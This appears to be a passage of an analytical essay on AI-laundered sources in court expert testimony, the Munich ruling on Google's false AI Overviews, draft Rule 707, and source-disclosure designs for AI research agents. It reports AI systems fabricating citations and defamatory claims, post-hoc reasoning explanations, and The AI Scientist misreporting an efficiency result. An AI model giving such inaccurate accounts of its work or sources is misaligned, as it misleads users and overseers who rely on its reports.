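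The criticism is a little hard on the judge, who did write that Hancock had given up his independent judgement in favour of "ready-made, AI-generated answers". But the risk it describes is real. If lawyers learn from *Kohls* only to check that every cited article exists, they will catch only the errors that are easiest to find. An expert could find every title in the *Celsius* report without having read any of the works.

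### When ChatGPT agrees with the expert

By contrast, the court in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025) allowed the testimony of an expert who had used ChatGPT. The plaintiff's expert had no formal credentials but claimed decades of practical experience. After finishing his report, he asked ChatGPT for the best way to secure a hammer head to its handle. The answer matched his opinion, and he said he was "quite amazed". The defendant asked the court to exclude his testimony, partly because he had used ChatGPT.

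The federal court in New York let the expert testify. He had formed his opinion from experience and written it down before he consulted ChatGPT, and he said he hadn't relied on the answer. The court saw no sign that he had used ChatGPT to give his report false authority.

Ranson and the hammer expert in *Ferlito* both said they had used AI to check work they had already done. Without the AI, the hammer expert still had decades of experience to rely on, but Ranson's calculation started more than three years too early.

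Letting the expert testify seems right, but a matching answer from ChatGPT adds very little support to his opinion. The answer may have come from an anonymous web page, or the wording of the question may have led to it. Justice Peter Lauwers of Ontario's Court of Appeal gives an example of such wording in Wilbur (2026), *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*. He points out that asking an AI tool to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues would produce a materially different result from asking it to compare the employee's *lack* of productivity.

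ChatGPT's agreement with an expert could still impress a jury. An expert who mentions it gives jurors a second opinion from something they can't question, much as the doctor in *James v. Ruiz* did by calling his findings consistent with an absent radiologist's report. The expert in *Ferlito* said he didn't rely on ChatGPT, which is a reason to keep its answer out. If he didn't rely on it, the answer isn't part of the basis for his opinion, and jurors don't need to hear it to understand how he reached that opinion.

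### What separates exclusion from admission

| Case | What the AI tool did | Problem with the sources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Celsius* (2023) | Wrote the report | The expert hadn't read them | Report excluded |
| *Weber* (2024) | Checked a calculation | The expert couldn't name them | Estimate rejected, mainly for other reasons |
| *Kohls* (2025) | Helped draft a declaration | Two articles didn't exist | Declaration excluded |
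| *Ferlito* (2025) | Agreed with a finished opinion | Unknown, but the opinion didn't depend on them | Testimony allowed |
| *Concord* (2025) | Formatted citations | A real article had an invented title and the wrong authors | One paragraph struck |
| *LeDoux* (2026) | Supplied citations | Several articles didn't exist | Report excluded and claims dismissed |

Only *Celsius* and *Weber* involve laundering, and *Weber* only in part. This is probably because unexamined sources are harder to detect than invented ones. An opponent can discover an invented article by searching for its title, but must question an expert under oath to learn that he never opened a real one. The published rulings therefore probably undercount unexamined sources.

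In these cases, an expert's chances of having an opinion admitted depended most on whether it had a basis independent of the AI tool. A judge can test this by setting aside everything the tool contributed and checking whether an opinion remains. Without the tool's contribution, the expert in *Ferlito* still had a complete opinion, while the expert in *Celsius* had none.

The courts also considered whether anyone had checked the sources. In *Concord*, a person had found the real article, and the court treated the error as serious but less grave than it had first appeared. In *Kohls*, nobody had checked the articles, and the court excluded the expert's entire declaration.

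The third consideration is whether the expert can explain the tool and its sources. *Weber* and *Wakefield* show the difference this can make. For a claim that came from a web page, the source usually matters more than how the tool works. Even a perfect explanation of language models would not have told the judge where Copilot got its prices for the Vanguard fund.

Drug and Device Law Blog argues that courts shouldn't admit AI-generated expert reports unless someone can validate how the algorithm works, which it understands to be impossible for most large language models. That requirement makes sense for a report like the one in *Celsius*, where nobody had done the reading, but it would be excessive for a chemist who uses an AI tool to find ten papers, reads them and draws her own conclusion. She doesn't need to explain how the tool works, just as she wouldn't need to explain a library catalogue.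 But she should be able to describe how she looked for papers that disagree, since the tool might have found only supporting ones.

Doing the reading also prepares an expert for cross-examination. Lauwers cites a 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that people who start with AI instead of their own reasoning often can't explain the answer minutes later. He has noticed the same thing in lawyers when judges press them with questions.

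### Machine evidence without an expert

In all of these cases, the other side could challenge an expert. Rule 702 is much less clear about AI output that reaches the jury without one. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

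A party whose expert relies on an AI tool must prove that the tool is reliable. The party might avoid this requirement by using the tool without an expert, which creates an odd incentive not to call one.

The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which it released for public comment in August 2025. Law360 quoted an early version of the draft, which was two sentences long. Under the first sentence, if a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and Rule 702 would have governed the same evidence from a human witness, the judge could admit it only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The second sentence exempted simple scientific instruments.

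Suppose an insurance investigator with no medical training told the driver's jury that, according to an AI search tool, damage of this kind takes years to develop. A doctor who gave that opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702. Under the draft, the insurer would have to show that the tool's answer was based on sufficient facts and a reliable method, which would be difficult if the tool's only source was an anonymous web page.

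### The objections to Rule 707

The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline in February 2026. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Most commentators thought "machine-generated" covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group, pointed out that the term includes technology that isn't AI. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, which would leave out machines that only store or transmit information.

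The more serious objection was that the rule would backfire. By setting conditions for admitting AI output without an expert, it might encourage parties to do without experts. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* (2026), Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". Her argument is stronger, at least on the law, because adding requirements to a practice that is already allowed doesn't make it easier. The rule could still make the practice more common if lawyers who had never thought of offering AI output on its own saw it as encouragement to do so.

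The U.S. Department of Justice, which had cast the only vote against releasing the draft, sent a 13-page letter. It argued that existing rules already cover the relevant evidence and that the new one would create problems "where few problems currently exist". Some commentators also thought it was too early for a rule. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed and told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Department calls many of the witnesses in those cases, so a stricter rule would burden it more than most, though its argument could still be right.

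Others objected to borrowing Rule 702's standards at all. One complained in the committee's *Evidence Rules Hearing* packet (2026) that judges would have to adapt "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to models and algorithms. The committee replied that experts often present AI output themselves, so separate standards would subject the same testimony to two tests.

### What the redraft would ask

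The committee rewrote the rule in response. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for instruments. It requires reasonable notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

An accompanying note says judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, what records the system keeps, and whether someone else can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the note says the judge should usually exclude that result, though good validation studies could make up for the missing explanation.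 It also suggests warning jurors not to assume that admitted AI evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine".

These questions suit facial recognition better than AI search answers, because a facial recognition system makes the judgement itself and its error rate is a good guide to the reliability of each match. A search tool could have an excellent overall record and still have taken its sentence about spinal discs from someone who was guessing. Under the note, judges should consider whether the inputs were sufficient. A court could count the retrieved pages as inputs, but the note's example is about training data.

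### A hearsay rule for machines

Bellin instead proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. A witness generally couldn't repeat ChatGPT's answers in court, just as she generally can't repeat what a neighbour told her. The existing exceptions to the hearsay rule would then help judges decide which AI statements to let in.

The committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, which an AI system can't undergo. This objection doesn't defeat Bellin's point, since courts also apply the rule to statements by dead people, who can't be cross-examined either. The greater difficulty is that hearsay exceptions often depend on human motives, such as a patient's reason to tell her doctor the truth. A language model has no comparable stake in being believed.

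If the investigator repeats an AI search tool's answer, and the tool took it from a web page that a person wrote, the page's claim is itself hearsay. The driver's lawyer can object to that claim whether or not the tool's own output counts as hearsay. The objection works best when the answer closely follows one page, and is harder to make when the tool has blended several pages with what it learned in training.

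### A rule on hold

On 7 May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to send the redraft out for a new round of comment. It wanted technical experts and practising lawyers to examine the text first and help decide whether courts need it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version was now more than three years from taking effect.

The committee scheduled a conference with such experts for 15 October, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 remains a draft, so federal judges who face AI output without an expert must rely on existing rules.

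### Making experts disclose their use of AI

Other courts have concentrated on disclosure. One of the strictest rules is a practice note from the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, which took effect in February 2025 and barred experts from using generative AI to draft any part of a report without the court's permission. An expert who got permission had to identify the parts that relied on AI, name the program and version, and include a record of how she had used it, which Ranson could not have provided.

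In England, the Civil Justice Council has consulted on rules for using AI to prepare court documents, including expert reports. Experts there must already disclose the material behind their reports, and that duty seems to cover an AI answer that shaped the expert's opinion.

Ontario's approach gives the judge more discretion. Under draft rules that Wilbur describes, a court could require a party offering AI-generated evidence to identify the system, its training data, inputs and prompts, and to support its validity and reliability. If the party hid the AI's role, the court would presume the evidence inadmissible. Lauwers, who chairs the committee that drafted the rules, expected revised text in November 2026.

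Prompts were the hardest part. They can distort the AI's answer, but they can also reveal a lawyer's strategy, so they may be covered by solicitor-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. The draft doesn't give the other side a right to see the prompts, but Lauwers warns that a judge may refuse evidence if the party keeps them secret. This seems a sensible compromise, because a party can still protect its strategy if it accepts that its evidence will be weaker.

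American federal courts have no equivalent rule for experts' use of AI, but their ordinary disclosure rule may cover some of it, since an AI answer that an expert read before forming her opinion is arguably something she "considered". The judge in *Kohls* also expected lawyers to ask their experts whether they had used AI and how they had verified its output.

For laundering, whether an expert opened the sources behind an AI answer matters more than how she got the answer. A complete record of prompts and software versions would show only how she got it. The expert in *Celsius* had not opened the sources.

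## The 2026 Munich ruling on who speaks in an AI search answer

When the driver reads an AI answer at home, there is no expert to question, so the search company may be the only one left to hold responsible. Munich Regional Court I (2026) held Google responsible for two AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams. The judgment is dated 28 May 2026 and became public in June.

### The protection search engines had

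German law treats a company as a direct infringer if its own conduct violates someone's rights, and as an indirect infringer if it only contributes to someone else's violation. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that an ordinary search engine is normally an indirect infringer. It has to act only after someone gives it specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance.

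The Federal Court reasoned that a search engine can't check whether every page is lawful before listing it, and that it can rarely find out who is right because it has no contact with the authors. The court also said that people need search engines to find their way around the web, and that a general duty to monitor pages might put search engines out of business. It had been a little stricter about autocomplete in 2013, when it held that Google is in principle responsible for the search terms it suggests, because its own program combines the words, but usually has to act only after learning of a possible violation. The European Union's Digital Services Act similarly protects companies that host other people's content until they learn that it is illegal.

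All these rules are based on the assumption that someone other than the search company wrote the harmful words, or at least typed them into a search box. If a web page calls a shop a fraud, the shop can sue the page's author, and the search engine has only helped people find the page. This assumption is harder to apply to an AI Overview because the search company's own software writes the sentences. If one of those sentences matches no page, the shop has no other author to sue.

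### What the AI Overviews claimed

One of the Munich publishers owns twelve publishing brands and runs an online shop. The other, its subsidiary, mainly publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". On 20 January 2026, that search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the shop lured customers into subscriptions, demanded money from people who had already paid, changed its name and web address to avoid identification, and ignored calls and letters. The overview ended with advice on what to do. Six days later, another overview added claims about unexpected bills for "Premium Gold Packages" and phone calls that had never taken place.

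Both overviews cited a law firm's article warning about a different company. The article didn't mention either publisher, and none of the linked pages connected them with that company. The system had apparently merged accounts of several businesses. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no such connection, and Google offered no substantial evidence against it.

The publishers' lawyer emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form. The publishers filled in the form, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, overviews had begun to include a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company, and Google argued that this made an injunction unnecessary. The court disagreed, because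 overviews vary from one search to the next and Google had not made a binding promise to stop, backed by a penalty.

### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

The court pointed out that the overviews confirmed the user's suspicion, sorted the material under new headings and gave advice, rather than just listing results. None of the linked pages used this form. The court gave most weight to the claims that appeared in none of those pages. It attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google had influence over its algorithms.

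The court then asked whether the reasons for protecting search engines still applied. Google can check an overview against the pages behind it without contacting their authors. Overviews are convenient, but people can navigate the web with links alone. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers might have had no remedy, since no page's author had made the false connection.

The court suggested that Google's duty to check might begin only when someone complains, though it didn't have to decide this because the publishers had complained. But it declined to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of two German rulings, suggests that this point may affect search companies more than the finding about authorship.

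Google argued that the links showed readers where the information came from, and that people know not to trust AI text blindly. In response, the court cited older press cases about people who read only the front page. A publisher can be liable for a headline that makes a complete claim, even if the article inside would correct it. The AI Overviews also made complete claims, with no hint in the text that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The comparison with front-page readers seems fair, since few people open the links in an AI summary.

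The judgment doesn't settle whether a prominent warning would have changed the result. Such a warning probably shouldn't, because attaching the same warning to every overview doesn't help readers spot the wrong sentence.

Google could in principle invoke freedom of expression, but the court gave this little weight because an algorithm had produced the opinions in the overviews and they expressed nobody's conviction. The court prohibited most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and did not limit the order to Germany. The publishers lost on a few points, including their objection to a claim that they worked with a debt collection agency. The court didn't think this claim was damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers hadn't disproved it.

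In June 2026, Google told Reuters that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). German procedure doesn't allow appeals to the Federal Court of Justice in interim cases, so a higher court in Munich would make the final decision on this interim order.

### Invented claims and repeated claims

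The false connection between the publishers and the other company was not laundering, because no source had made that connection and anyone who compared the overview with the law firm's article could have seen the mistake.

A less noticed part of the judgment is much closer to laundering. Google defended some of the claims by pointing to review sites and forums, where customers had complained about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and name changes. Because the claims could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, Google had to show that they were true. The court held that reviews by unknown users were not enough, and that Google hadn't shown that it or its AI had checked them in any way.

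Google replied that it had only made other people's statements available. The court rejected this because the overview had reworded them. The judges note that the reviews don't contain the claims "so und wörtlich", roughly "in this form and word for word" (LG München I, 2026, official German text). They did not rule on overviews that copy a reviewer's sentence exactly or introduce it with "one customer complained that".

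| What the search page shows | How the Munich court's reasoning applies | Is it laundering? |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a page with a false claim | Google must act after notice of an obvious violation | No |
| A false claim that no linked page makes | It is Google's own statement | No |
| A damaging claim reworded from unchecked reviews | It is Google's own statement, and Google must show that it is true | Yes |
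| A damaging claim copied word for word from unchecked reviews | Open | Yes |

Exact copying would be an odd reason to protect Google. The answer about the driver's spine matched its page word for word, but that left him no better informed. Courts bar experts who act as conduits for someone else's claim, yet search engines have been protected because they were conduits. Attribution is a better reason for leniency than exact copying because it at least tells the reader who made the claim.

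Two of the court's main reasons are weaker when an overview faithfully repeats a false source. Comparing the overview with the page would only show that they match, so Google would have to investigate the facts, which the Federal Court thought search engines usually can't do. The victim could also sue the page's author, if the author can be found. The remaining reason is that whoever makes a damaging claim must be able to support it, and this decided the claims that may have come from reviews.

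### Berlin and other courts

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, took nearly the opposite view of how readers understand AI search answers. A perfume company wanted to stop AI answers from using its trademarks when people asked for cheaper imitations. The published judgment omits the search engine's name, but the two features it describes match Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The court held that a reasonably attentive user recognises such an answer as a new format for search results and doesn't expect the operator to write its own content. In its view, the operator didn't need a disclaimer.

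The two outcomes are compatible because the test in trademark law is different. An operator infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and someone looking for an imitation perfume is unlikely to think the search engine sells it. The perfume company also didn't complain that the AI had invented anything.

The reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Berlin judges wrote that the operator has no influence on the choice of sources, while the Munich judges held that only Google can influence the algorithms. The Munich judges seem closer to the truth, because a search company designs the ranking that determines which pages the model reads, even if no employee picks them by hand.

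In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted liability in principle under competition law, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. In May 2026 a higher court in Hamm found a similar duty in unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may be the first to give a nationwide answer. The Berlin ruling suggests the courts agree less than Vetrugno thinks.

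American law protects online services more broadly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The protection doesn't cover content that the service helped to create or develop, so an American court hearing a case like the Munich one would also ask who wrote the text. Google would have a better claim to protection for an overview that closely repeats a web page than for one that invents a scandal. American defamation plaintiffs generally have to prove that the defendant was at fault, and often that the statement was false. The Munich publishers didn't have to prove fault, and Google had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true.

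### Should the operator answer for every sentence?

The case for liability is strongest when the AI invents a claim, because often nobody else would be liable for it. The operator also built the system, earns money from it and presents the answer in its own voice. It can correct the mistake for all later readers, while the company harmed by the mistake can't.

The main argument against liability is that it would make operators too cautious. Grünecker's lawyers note that the software writes a new answer for each query, and they expect that attributing every answer to the provider would encourage overly restrictive moderation. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) says Google could withdraw AI Overviews from Germany, whereas a chatbot company has little else to offer and might leave the country. It also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks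 liability could make many uses of AI agents commercially unviable.

An operator might answer fewer questions if one damaging false claim costs it far more than an answer earns. Suppose, using invented figures, that an answer earns one cent and such a claim costs €10,000. Answering is then profitable only if fewer than one answer in a million contains a damaging false claim. Audits have found unsupported claims far more often than that, though few of them damage anyone's reputation. An answer may be worth much more than a cent to the reader, but the operator has no reason to count that value. It might refuse questions about named companies or cite only large publishers, which often have lawyers to check what they print. Its answers would then leave out small sites, which are sometimes the first to report a real scam.

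This argument is strongest against a duty to confirm that every sentence is accurate before showing it, which the Munich court did not clearly impose. Checking an answer after a complaint takes much less work. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it gave the court no evidence of this.

The greater danger may come when a shop that really does cheat its customers objects to an accurate summary of their reviews. Google would have to show that the reviews were true, and since it usually couldn't, it would probably remove the summary. Allowing Google to keep customers' complaints if it clearly attributes them would reduce this risk, though readers would then have to decide for themselves whether to believe the reviewers.

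The publishers won under a right that protects a company's reputation, so the ruling helps the people and businesses an answer describes rather than those who read it. The driver couldn't use that right, because a false sentence about spinal discs damages nobody's reputation. The sleep supplement's seller could sue over an overview that called the product a scam, but would be unlikely to complain about one that repeated "up to 40% faster". Such liability gives operators a reason to remove accusations but little reason to check advertising claims.

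## What an AI research agent should disclose about its sources

The liability rules that protect a shop from a false accusation do little to help someone who asks an AI tool whether a sleep supplement works. She has to judge the evidence herself, which she can do only if the tool discloses enough about where the evidence came from. Courts have spent fifty years working out what listeners need to know about an expert's sources, and four of their tests work fairly well as questions about an AI answer.

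Lawyers have similarly begun to apply the rules for expert testimony to AI. *Treat Your AI Like an Opposing Expert* (2026), a guide from the law firm Faegre Drinker, advises attorneys to evaluate AI output as they would an opposing expert's opinion under Rule 702. It cites *Joiner* for the point that an expert's own say-so can't bridge the gap between data and conclusion. This is good advice for lawyers who cross-examine experts, but most users of AI search don't know what to ask, so the system would have to provide the answers unprompted.

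### Four legal tests as questions about an answer

An AI research agent can adapt Rule 703's test of reasonable reliance by asking whether a competent person in the field would rely on this source for this claim. A pharmacist might rely on the seller's page for the supplement's price and ingredients, but not for whether it works. A single rating for the whole website can't express that difference, so the agent has to judge a source separately for each claim. It also has to decide which field is relevant, whereas an expert witness already has one. That is easy enough for a question about sleep, but no profession has an agreed method for judging whether a shop is honest.

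In *Mejia*, the court asked whether an expert had analysed his sources or merely repeated them. An AI system that weighs a source should leave traces of that, such as a search for contrary evidence or a page it opened and rejected. The model's explanation of its reasoning is weaker evidence, because the model may have written it after settling on the answer. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods of detecting whether a claim came from the retrieved passages or from the model's memory. The best signal reflected what was already in the model's memory rather than what the model had used, and it wasn't accurate enough to act on. A system can therefore honestly list the pages it retrieved and opened, but it can't yet reliably identify which of them shaped the answer.

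The reasoning in *Smith* suggests asking what support an answer would still have if its source were wrong. Four blogs seem to support the seller's 40% claim, but they copied it from the seller's page, so the test has to exclude them too, which leaves the claim with no support. By contrast, the date of a famous battle would still have support if almost any single page were wrong.

The distinction in *Sanchez* between background information and case-specific facts needs more adjustment. Courts are lenient about background because they assume a field has vetted it, and nobody can assume that about a web page. The distinction is still useful because people often apply general claims to their own decisions. The claim that disc damage takes years to develop is general, but the driver's lawsuit depends on his own spine. A good answer would point this out and say that the search tool doesn't have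 his scan. If he mentioned the lawsuit, the system also has a reason to vet the general claim more strictly, since he may be about to give up a legal right because of it.

### Where the comparison with court fails

In court, the opposing lawyer asks these questions because awkward answers help their client, and overlooking a weak source could lose them the case. The user of an AI tool has no such opponent. Developers can build some of that scrutiny into the system, but an AI reviewer loses nothing if it overlooks a weak source. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a research agent that scores the quality of its sources and records disagreements between them. The paper warns that early search results can still bias the outcome, and that people should check the agent's reports before using them in medicine, law or finance.

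An AI research agent's disclosures should rest on records that somebody else can check. The sentence "I verified this source" adds little when a language model writes it, because the model doesn't risk prosecution for lying, as an expert witness under oath does.

An AI research agent also has no judge to keep unreliable material out. The nearest equivalent is often an instruction to prefer good sources, which can have little effect. Even when its instructions listed trusted sites, the Icelandic referendum service mostly cited others.

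The user has to decide both whether a source is reliable and what to conclude from it, jobs that a court divides between judge and jury. A judge can read an unsigned report, decide that it is unreliable and keep it from the jurors. But by the time the driver opens a web page to decide whether it deserves his attention, he has already read that damage of this kind takes years to develop, so rejecting the page can't keep the claim from him.

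### How much a reader should see

Rule 703 keeps the weak material behind an expert's opinion from jurors, partly because hearing it makes them more likely to believe it, but many proposals for AI transparency would show users everything. Evidence supports both positions. References make people trust an answer more even when the links are broken or invented, and one person Warren and colleagues interviewed took a link as a sign that the system "actually went in and did research". But hiding the source would leave the reader with a confident claim and no reason to doubt it.

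Rule 703 offers a way to reconcile the two, because it restricts one side more than the other. The opposing party, which usually wants to raise doubts, may freely reveal the basis of an expert's opinion, while the party that called her must first meet a strict test. An AI answer should likewise lead with the facts an opposing lawyer would bring out, such as who paid for the study. Details that would impress a reader can wait until she asks for them. For example, a row of five website icons or a notice that the agent read 47 pages makes an answer look thorough without helping anyone judge the claim.

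Courts' trouble with limiting instructions suggests that a warning beside an unqualified claim won't be enough. If an answer states "about 40% faster" as a fact, with a small label about the seller underneath, the reader has to absorb the claim and discount it at the same time. The sentence itself should attribute the claim to the seller. An AI system can do this more easily than a judge can correct a witness, because it can revise the sentence before anyone reads it.

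### Linking each claim to its evidence

Rasheed and colleagues propose a fuller record, which they call claim-level auditability. Every important claim in a research agent's report would link to the specific evidence for it. The agent would store these links in a graph, a network of connected entries. A source entry holds the page's address, an excerpt and a timestamp. A reasoning entry holds an inference, its type (such as deduction or synthesis) and the name of the model that made it. A claim entry holds a statement and its location in the report. Each connection is labelled to show whether one entry supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. Each "supports" connection has a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the evidence implies the claim.

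Disclosure should let an independent reviewer check a claim without repeating the research, and with far less effort than the agent spent producing it. Rasheed and colleagues define four measures of how well an answer allows this. The last column below shows how they apply to an answer that repeats the seller's 40% claim and cites the seller and all four blogs.

| Measure | Calculation | Supplement answer |
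|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path to a source ÷ all claims | 1 ÷ 1 = 100% |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim ÷ all citations | 5 ÷ 5 = 100% |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the system reports ÷ all such conflicts | No conflicts to report |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to check a claim | Probably a few |

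The laundered answer scores very well on Rasheed and colleagues' four measures. They also want the graph to record how reliable each source is, but none of the measures depends on that reliability. Their proposal would do much more against misquotation, and against reports that hide disagreement, than against a bad source that nobody contradicts.

One worked example shows how to calculate the measures. It asks whether retrieval makes long answers more accurate, and has four sources and three claims. A version without visible reasoning scores 33% for coverage, 25% for soundness and zero for transparency, because it hides two contradictions. A version with the full graph scores 100% on all three. The example doesn't show that a working research agent could achieve those scores or that readers would benefit.

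Rasheed and colleagues argue, against some engineers, that ordinary activity logs are not enough. They cite The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own machine-learning experiments. It reported that a method had improved training efficiency, although the method needed 23% more computation. The logs showed which programs had run but not why the system had counted higher accuracy as efficiency, and independent evaluators spent hours tracing the mistake. A log entry explaining the system's reasoning might have revealed the mistake sooner, but a model would write that entry, and its account of its own reasoning may be wrong. An auditor should therefore give more weight to entries that software records automatically, such as page addresses and times.

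### Counting origins instead of pages

A different test would catch the supplement answer. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a model that grades search agents. The grader must trace each cited source to its "evidence root", where its evidence originated, and count roots instead of outlets. Reposts and paraphrases share a root with the original, as do two articles that republish the same press release. A summary of what several outlets reported adds no new root. An answer passes if its sources have at least two roots, so the supplement answer would fail because it has only one.

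In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether models take shared origins into account without such instructions. They wrote 100 pairs of page collections about fictional subjects. Within each pair, the pages had the same neutral style, and only two citations differed. All the pages in one collection led back to a single origin, while those in the other led back to two independent ones.

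GPT-5.5 treated the claim as established in 4 of the 100 collections with a single origin and in 93 of those with two. Claude Opus 4.8 was more cautious but still distinguished between them, treating the claim as established in none of the single-origin collections and 50 of those with two. GPT-4o treated it as established every time. Only three of the twelve models changed their answers decisively in response to the citations, so an agent's ability to count origins depends heavily on the model that runs it. Newer models may do better.

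Telling a model that several reports come from the same source doesn't always help. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models with false reports about invented people. A small model, phi4, accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies of it. In a related test, it ignored a note explaining that the copies shared a source. Gemini 2.5 Pro took such notes into account. Without one, it accepted 59% of the claims after three identical reports and 100% after three differently worded reports. A blogger who rewords a seller's claim may therefore mislead a model more than one who copies and pastes it.

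The collections in *LaunderBench* always showed which page cited which. Bloggers often omit citations, so a system on the open web has to infer copying from publication dates and similar wording, and it will sometimes be wrong. Its disclosure therefore needs a way to report that the relationship between two sources is unknown. Otherwise the system would probably count undetected copies as independent sources.

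### What products show and what companies keep

Some tools already supply parts of such a record. According to Onweller and colleagues, Anthropic's Citations API, a service for software developers, returns references to the exact characters in a source document. This makes misquotation much easier to notice, because a reader can compare "about 40% faster" with the seller's own words. Warren's interviewees wanted such excerpts because they reduce the work of checking. But an exact passage can leave out what matters most, such as the seller's funding note at the bottom of the page.

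Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* explains that users of Deep Research, Gemini's research agent, can choose the sources for a report before the agent starts. The unofficial guide at ai-toolbox.co says the agent then typically visits 30 to 60 websites and shows them in a live list, so the user can spot weak ones but can't reject any during the run. It says Gemini then saves the research plan, the progress list and the finished report. A saved list of visited pages is a good start on a full record, but the user still has to work out which sites copied from one another.

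Google has also made sources more prominent in ordinary search. *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announces clearer links and more context about sources in AI Overviews and AI Mode. *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the changes include more links within the text of answers, and that Google is testing clickable names of creators and publishers in video results. A publisher's name helps readers who know the publisher, but it doesn't show whether the publisher did its own reporting.

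For public services, Einarsson and colleagues recommend a more systematic approach, in which the service logs the sources it cites, has people audit them, and publishes measures of source trustworthiness along with its other test results. A government buying an AI service could then ask where its answers come from as well as how accurate they are. Published averages would help with choosing or improving a service, but someone reading one answer still wouldn't know whether it was among the 35% with a source that a reviewer had flagged. Einarsson and colleagues also mention Content Credentials, a technical standard for attaching information about origin to digital material, which could help show where a document came from but not whether its author knew the subject.

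Benchmarks give developers little reason to build agents that connect each claim to its citation, the supporting passage and the reliability of the source. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that checks all of these together.

Prosecutors may give companies a stronger reason to keep records. On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for evaluating compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the U.S. government now calls "Super Intelligence". Robinson (2026) describes the memo behind it in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. Under the memo, prosecutors should consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions and warnings that people gave, and of what the system did. One sample question is whether independent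 staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems. Prosecutors should also examine whether it was reasonable for a company to choose zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI provider doesn't store prompts and outputs.

The DOJ guidance creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require any particular way of keeping records. It is about corporate crime, so it doesn't give someone with a question about a supplement the right to see any records. A company's account of what its agent did could also be reliable even if the agent read five bad pages. Still, the logs that would satisfy a prosecutor contain much of what a source record needs. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes the guidance's warning that instructions to "follow the law" don't by themselves establish that a program is effective. Instructions to use good sources may not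 be enough to establish that an agent uses them, either.

### A disclosure in two layers

The design below combines the court rules with the AI research. It is not an existing standard, and nobody has tested it on readers.

The first layer is a short label beside a claim. It gives the kind of source, what the system did and didn't check, and whether the sources are independent. For the supplement, the answer and its label might look like this.

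| Part | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Answer | The search found no independent test of this supplement. The seller reports that people fell asleep up to 40% faster in its own pilot study of 30 customers. |
| Kind of source | The seller, which paid for the study |
| Checked | The seller's page contains this claim |
| Not checked | The study's data and methods |
| Independence | One source. Four blogs repeat the seller's figure |

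The label has fewer than 40 words and no score. Almost anyone can understand and dispute a description like "the seller", whereas a trust rating of 0.4 would need an explanation. The label also shows that the system did very little checking. For the driver's question, it would list an anonymous web page as the only source and include a note that the answer contains nothing about his own scan.

The second layer is a full record for auditors, journalists and determined users. The invented entries below show how much detail the record would need.

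| Entry | Supplement example |
|---|---|
| Question and date | "Does this supplement help people fall asleep?", 5 December 2026 |
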